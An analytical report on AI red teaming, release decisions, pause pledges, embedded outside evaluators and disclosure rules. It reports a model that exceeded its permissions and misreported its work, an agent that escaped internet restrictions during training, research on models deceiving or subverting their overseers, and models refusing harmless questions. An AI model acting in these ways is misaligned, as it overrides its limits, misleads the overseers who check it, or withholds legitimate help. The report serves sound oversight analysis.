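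Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when it was unsafe to do so. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. These results may well be connected, because a model trained to keep going will finish more work but may also continue when it should stop and ask. Jain described a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

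OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month despite its Critical rating for cybersecurity, believing it could control access to a dangerous skill. But the reported fault in GPT-6.1 Astra was in how the model treated its instructions and limits, and limiting which customers had access wouldn't have fixed that. A trustworthy customer could still have asked for a small software change and got a large one, along with a false account of what the model had done.

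The decision is good evidence that a company can act on bad test results without an outside veto. It was a setback for OpenAI, which had designed the model for ChatGPT and for Codex, its coding product, and whose developer conference was a day away. The setback was limited because GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, so customers still had a recent model. OpenAI was also under scrutiny for incidents involving its agents, and Altman had just joined calls for slower development. A company with an older product and less scrutiny might have decided differently.

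OpenAI hasn't said publicly who made the decision. Jain explained the reasons, but she may have been describing a recommendation from her own staff, a ruling by Altman or a request from the board's committee. This matters because a decision by Altman, as chief executive, would last only as long as he held the same view. OpenAI also hasn't said what "the bar" is, so if it launches a later version of the model, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered the bar. They could tell if OpenAI published a figure such as how often the model exceeded its permissions in a fixed set of tasks.

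### Promises to pause

Several companies have promised to halt development in some circumstances, which is a much bigger step than shelving one model. Microsoft has promised that if it finds a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it will pause both development and deployment until mitigation practices can address the risk. The promise makes no exception for cases where competitors do not pause.

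Anthropic used to make a similar promise without that exception, pledging to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew the unconditional pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

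There is a serious argument for a condition like this. If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, companies that take fewer precautions will release the same dangerous models a few months later. The careful developer also loses money and influence it could have used to make the others behave better. But the condition makes the promise weakest when competition is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to skip precautions. If two equally advanced developers both have this rule, neither will pause, even if both would prefer to.

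OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a milder condition. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it must first announce this publicly.

Microsoft's promise is now stricter on paper than Anthropic's. It may also be easier to keep, because Microsoft can sell other companies' models while it pauses its own. Anthropic has no such substitute for Claude, so a long pause would threaten its whole business. The difference may simply be that Anthropic had to confront the difficulty of keeping such a promise sooner. Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced a pause under its framework, so nobody knows how firmly it would keep its promise.

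The promise also depends on Microsoft's executives, who would decide whether they could "sufficiently" mitigate a risk without needing any outside body to agree. Microsoft can change the promise too. Its Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews any changes to the framework, and Microsoft publishes important ones within 30 days of adopting them. In principle, it could drop the promise and release a model before telling the public. Publishing changes 30 days before they take effect would be a small burden and would give employees and customers time to object.

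A pause also takes time to carry out. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run got around the restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. That is about five times OpenAI's 30-minute limit for its most severe alerts, though this one may have had a lower rating. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, a far broader pause than the incident required. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

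### Executives or an independent veto

The best argument for leaving the decision to executives is that they see more of the problem. A red team sees how an AI medical assistant fails, but it doesn't usually measure how many patients the assistant would help, or how often tired doctors make the same mistakes. Executives can also fund a fix. Kevin Scott can move engineers from one project to another, while a red teamer with a veto could only keep blocking the release.

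A veto might also make the red team less useful. Developers have a reason to hide weaknesses from a tester who can stop their launch, whereas Microsoft's team works closely with developers and learns how the product is built. Testers might also become more cautious about what they report, because it is easier to call something bad when somebody else has to decide what to do about it.

The best argument against executive control is that the same people answer for the product's success. Scott helps lead the Council that oversees AI risk and is also responsible for Microsoft's AI technology. He may be conscientious, but he will hear about a missed launch date from customers, investors and his own staff, and may never hear from the person a flaw would have harmed. OpenAI's testers felt rushed over GPT-4o in 2024 because of a date the company's leaders had chosen.

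Public evidence isn't enough to tell how often executives overrule their testers, because companies have good reasons to announce that they stopped a launch and even better reasons not to disclose that they ignored a warning. The India test took about two years to reach the newspapers, and Microsoft reportedly denied it before confirming it. A list of known cases will therefore make executives look more careful than they are, unless employees leak ignored warnings as reliably as companies announce stopped launches.

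A temporary hold would keep most of the benefits of both systems. The head of the red team could stop a launch for ten working days, but only for a finding above an agreed severity. An executive could end the hold early by signing a statement that named the finding and gave the reasons for launching anyway. The statement would go directly to a committee of the board, so directors wouldn't have to rely on the chief executive to tell them about it.

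The hold would be fairly cheap compared with a serious failure. If a delay costs $2 million a working day, a full hold of ten working days costs $20 million. If the failure would cost $500 million in compensation and lost business, the hold pays for itself whenever the extra time has more than a 4% chance of preventing it. The true threshold is probably lower, because the company's own losses leave out much of the harm to other people. For a weaker finding or a smaller product, the hold could easily cost more than it saves, so it should apply only to severe findings.

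For the hold to work, the company would have to define a launch as the first use by anyone outside the company, including in a small test in one country. The release software should also block any product that is under a hold. Otherwise the red team's objection would be on file while the product was already running, as reportedly happened with OpenAI's objection over India. The company could then publish each year how many holds its red team had placed and how many its executives had ended early.

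## Checking the team's work from outside the company

Suppose a hospital is choosing an AI assistant to summarise patients' records, and the supplier says experts red teamed it. The hospital can't read the test reports or attend the release review, so it has to judge the claim from what the supplier publishes and what any outsiders who have seen more can tell it. Two academic papers give it reasons to ask further questions.

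### The academic criticism

Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that the term "red teaming" is too vague given how much companies and regulators rely on it. They cite a US executive order that mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as structured testing to find flaws. The order left open which flaws testers should look for, who should take part, and what a company should do with the findings. The paper concludes that presenting red teaming as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater", precautions that make people feel safer without protecting them.

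Its evidence comes partly from six exercises: tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Claude, plus the public event at DEF CON. Testers found harmful or risky behaviour in every exercise, but examples were published from only three, including all 38,961 attacks from one of them. Companies often withheld the details of their fixes, so the researchers found it hard to tell whether they had worked. None of the six exercises led to a decision to withhold the model.

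That last finding is weaker than it looks, because the researchers found their cases in public reports and news stories, and a company that cancels a model after a bad test has little reason to write about it. OpenAI has since shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The finding about fixes is more damaging, because it holds even for exercises that companies chose to publicise.

The researchers also surveyed 104 papers on attacking and testing generative AI. About two-thirds dealt only with outputs whose harm people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone rejects, such as leaking private data. The researchers consider this a poor use of effort, partly because models trained to avoid disputed content sometimes refuse to answer harmless questions, such as how to buy a can of Coke. But a harm can be hard to define and still be serious. For example,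 reasonable people may disagree about the right reply to a grieving user, but a company should still test for bad replies.

The researchers object that outsiders can't tell a thorough red-teaming exercise from a superficial one. They don't want companies to stop red teaming. In all six cases, they write, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Majumdar and colleagues object instead that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in the model and neglect the people, software and organisations around it. They want red teams to question a system at seven stages, from inception to retirement. A red team for the hospital's assistant would first ask whether the hospital needs AI for this job at all. Years later, when the hospital replaces the assistant, the team would check whether patients' details remain in old backups.

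This paper relies on the history of red teaming and earlier research rather than examining new projects. It cites Microsoft's own account of its operations as one source for the claim that testing focuses too narrowly on models.

Microsoft agrees with much of the criticism but says its team already works differently. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red teaming and try to answer some of it. They warn that attacks on a model alone may not work on the finished product, and that testers who ignore the surrounding software will miss important flaws. As evidence of their own approach, they can point to their theft of private data through a little-used language, the tests in which they pose as ordinary users, and their repeated rounds of attack and repair.

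This is a good answer to the criticism that red teams look only at models. It is less convincing for the earlier stages of a product's life, because all five of Microsoft's published case studies begin with a working model or application. Microsoft's Sensitive Use reviewers may ask whether a product should exist, but they do so outside the red team.

Microsoft's account does less to answer Feffer and his colleagues. The company chose its five case studies from more than 80 operations, and only the one about the outdated video component describes the repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues list how to standardise reporting as an open question and offer their five-part description of attacks as a start.

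### What to ask the supplier

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* includes a bank of questions for red teams to answer before, during and after a project. A customer can put the most useful ones to a supplier:

- Which version did the team test, and which safeguards were on?
- Which harms did the team look for, and which did it knowingly leave out?
- Who were the testers, and how much time and access did they have?
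- What result would have counted as a failure?
- Who repaired the faults, and did anyone test the repairs?

A supplier might tell the hospital that "over 100 experts rigorously tested our model". That could be true even if nobody had tried the assistant on a medical record. A better answer would be: "Three security testers and two nurses spent four weeks on version 2.1 with its filters on. They looked for false summaries and for leaks between patients' files, but didn't test languages other than English. They found 14 faults. Our developers have repaired 12, and the testers have rechecked those repairs. The other two are described in the user manual."

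The second answer would help an attacker very little, but the hospital can act on it. If many of its patients write to their doctors in Polish, the hospital knows it needs another test.

### Contractors, universities and government institutes

The hospital might reasonably trust an outside tester more. How much more depends on who pays the tester, what the tester can see, and whether the company can stop the results from being released.

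Hiring contractors is the most common arrangement and usually the least independent. Besides its ten general red teaming firms, Microsoft worked with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Microsoft presumably pays the firms, and such contracts would normally specify what they may publish. Contractors can still do excellent work, but a company that commissions ten reviews and releases only the three most flattering will mislead its customers, even if all three are accurate.

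Microsoft's gifts to 18 university labs are part of its External Red Team Alliance, announced in July 2026. Microsoft says it attached no conditions because it doesn't want to steer the research towards its products. The labs are therefore freer than contractors, but Microsoft isn't paying them to test any particular product. Some labs study how attackers can manipulate AI systems, and others how AI can help defenders. Their work may improve everybody's methods without showing whether Copilot is safe. A lab that hopes for a second gift might also hesitate to embarrass Microsoft.

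Microsoft is recruiting outside specialists through the same alliance. They will see more of the products than the universities do, but they will be helping the red team, so they aren't an independent check on it.

Government institutes have expertise that companies can't easily hire. McCann (2026), in *The New Standard*, reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI in the US and the AI Security Institute in the UK test their most advanced models before deployment. Meta wasn't part of the announcement. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, said this testing depends on national security expertise that only such institutes and their government partners have.

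The institutes can publish at least some of their results, as CAISI did with the success rates of its attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is unclear whether the 2026 agreements let them publish a bad result over a company's objection. McCann describes no power to block a release. The agreements also focus on national security and large-scale public safety, so neither institute is likely to notice that a hospital's AI assistant misreads a blank allergy field.

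### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman of OpenAI matched the pledge the same month.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, the non-profit that had complained about its limited time with OpenAI's o3, had begun this work. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that outsiders can read the sensitive material and publish their conclusions.

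UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It has given up the right to block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material, details of model architecture and a few other kinds of information. METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

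METR was the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. When Anthropic says an outsider reviewed a model, it therefore helps to know the outsider's level.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the people or systems that control them. One question is whether strong evaluations and red teaming can provoke this behaviour.

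*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review in which another assessor, Transluce, will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment evaluations detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. If Transluce finds that they miss a common kind of deception, readers will have reason to doubt OpenAI's earlier reassuring results.

OpenAI limits Apollo's assessment to agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing isn't technically feasible, but it has agreed not to hide data just because they look bad. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others.

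Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also restrict how it can use those conversations. Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

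Several researchers think these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

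Von Arx's point about Slack is serious. Assessors can only request documents they know to ask for, but by reading staff messages they may find a problem that nobody thought to mention. Even some of OpenAI's own staff failed to recognise the importance of the models' message board before the Hugging Face breach. Slack also contains a lot of personal and commercial information, so a company could reasonably want strict rules on what assessors copy or publish, but this is a weaker reason to keep them out altogether.

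Assessors also depend on employees who feel free to speak. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report, says that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, frightened employees will tell an assessor much less than the written terms allow.

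Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to choose such credible assessors, but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right. The programme will probably produce better evidence than an ordinary contract would, but it gives assessors much less access than employees have.

### Who pays the evaluators

Funding is the least settled part of these arrangements. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, and was discussing pilots in which non-profits would use their own funds. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would probably not meet that standard, because it already had a joint business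 group with Anthropic.

Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might meet that standard, because it is large enough to manage without Anthropic, but it might still not want to lose a valuable partner.

Goodfire's work with OpenAI raises a similar question. Its researchers will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own staff, though they will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

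In the table, "not established" again means that the sources cited for the arrangement don't give the answer.

| Outside check | Who pays | Access | May it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's specialist firms | Probably Microsoft | Not established | Not established |
| 18 university labs | Microsoft, through gifts | Not established | Not established; Microsoft doesn't direct the research |
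| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Not established | Advanced models before deployment | Not established for the 2026 agreements |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not at the highest level in October 2026 | Not established |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not established | Narrow reviews | With Anthropic's permission |
| METR at Anthropic | Not established | Close to an employee's | Yes, with narrow redactions |
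| Apollo at OpenAI | Not established | Agreed claims, models, periods and staff | Yes, with redactions and limits on what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Not established | Records and saved versions from the largest reinforcement learning run | Not established |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not established | Internal alignment evaluations, on site for six weeks | Expects to publish |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not established | Internal workings of models in training | Yes, but it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

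Even the best of these arrangements covers only part of what a customer needs. The embedded evaluators mostly study whether powerful models deceive or evade their developers, so the hospital could read an excellent METR report on the model inside its assistant and still not know whether one patient's notes can appear in another patient's summary.

### What the rules require

Companies can change or end a voluntary arrangement, so legal requirements could give the hospital firmer assurance. However, existing rules mostly cover the risks of the largest models, and they require documents more often than independent audits.

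The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. For the most capable models, the code asks developers to report their safety tests to the EU's AI Office, though the public may get only a summary. It also asks them to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone suitable. Microsoft and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta declined.

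A company can also follow one part of the code without publishing any red team results. Microsoft says it was among the first to release a data summary and a model card under the code's transparency chapter, for its image generator MAI-Image-1. These documents usefully describe the model and its training data, but they are not an outside test.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require an outside audit, so a company could comply by stating that it used no outside evaluators. A developer that removes sensitive material from a published document must describe and justify the removal, much as METR and Apollo can do in their reports.

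In SB 53, "catastrophic" refers only to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An AI assistant that confused two patients' allergies could cause a death and still fall far short of this threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, but its audit terms and its status in December 2026 are unclear. The descriptions of the other laws and the EU code follow the versions adopted in 2025, and later amendments may have changed the details.

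The White House accord of 29 September 2026 goes further on outside checks but isn't binding. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it; Microsoft isn't listed among the signatories. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a statement in which OpenAI described its commitment as independent assessment of its safety controls. OpenAI presented its four pilots as a step towards meeting that commitment.

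Because of the word "or" in the pledge, a company could satisfy it with either an auditor or an evaluator, and could choose one it already does business with. An auditor would normally check the company against a stated standard and give an opinion on whether it had complied. An evaluator might run one set of tests on one model.

| Rule | Is it binding? | What the public gets | Outside check | Status |
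|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No, but the AI Act is | Summaries, where needed | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | None required; developers must disclose any use of evaluators | In effect from January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Safety framework | Not established | Takes effect January 2027 |
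| Illinois SB 315 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| White House accord | No | Not established | An external auditor or evaluator | Signed September 2026 |

Courts can also check a company's work, though usually after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reports that state attorney general Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI may contest this, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents that it would not otherwise publish.

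### What Microsoft, Google and Meta disclose

A customer can learn roughly what each company's red team does, but very little about how well it works. "Undisclosed" in the next table means the company accounts cited so far contain no figure. Google or Meta, in particular, may have published one elsewhere.

| Item | Microsoft | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the red team | Published | Published | Partly published, mainly for its newest models |
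| Number of projects | Published: 67 in 2024, more than 100 in 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Findings | Partly published, as selected cases | Partly published, as general lessons and model reports | Partly published, in model reports |
| Share of findings fixed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Number of launches delayed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Budget | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

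Microsoft is the most open of the three about how much work its team does. But a count of projects measures effort, not how many faults the team found or how many developers repaired. If the team had found 500 serious faults in 2025 and developers had repaired 50 of them, "more than 100 operations" would still be true.

### What companies could safely publish

Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Anyone who reads a report that includes a working attack can use it to repeat the attack, which may also work on a competitor's model. Developers may also need months to fix a fault that an attacker could exploit within hours.

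Publication could also make testers less frank. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* cites earlier work warning that people may share less about weaknesses if they treat red teaming as an audit. A tester who expects a journalist to read the report may write "some inconsistency in access controls" instead of "I read the finance director's email", which is the detail the developer needs.

These are strong arguments for keeping individual reports private, at least until the developers have fixed the fault, but much weaker ones against publishing yearly totals. Microsoft already publishes how many flaws outsiders report to its Security Response Center, and that number doesn't help anyone break into Copilot. It could also publish how many faults its own red team finds. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* also considers the cost of an exercise fairly safe to release, and argues that reports should name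 any important risks the team knowingly left untested.

A company could publish, once a year and for all its products together:

- the number of serious faults its red team found before launch;
- the share that developers repaired before launch, and the share that passed a retest;
- the number of launches it delayed because of a finding, and for how long;
- the number of staff days and the money it spent on testing.

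The company should avoid publishing separate figures for each product. If it reported one critical, unrepaired fault in its payroll assistant, attackers would know where to look. Combining the figures and publishing them a few months late would remove most of that risk.

Some technical details should still go to people who can use them. Majumdar and colleagues propose coordination centres to pass reports of AI flaws to the affected companies. Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report tagged with the name of a Llama model. They would also give legal protection to outside researchers who test in good faith. A company could then learn about a weakness in its model before the public did.

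If companies publish totals and customers judge them by the share of faults repaired, a manager may press testers to leave the most awkward faults off the list. A company that found 100 faults and repaired 90 could report 100% by never recording the other ten. Developers might also mark a fault as repaired when they have only blocked the exact prompt that revealed it.

An outside evaluator could check for unlisted faults and failed repairs without publishing any attacks. It would compare the testers' logs with the official list of faults, then retest a random sample of those marked as repaired. If a tenth of the repairs didn't work, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one failed repair (1 − 0.9^30).
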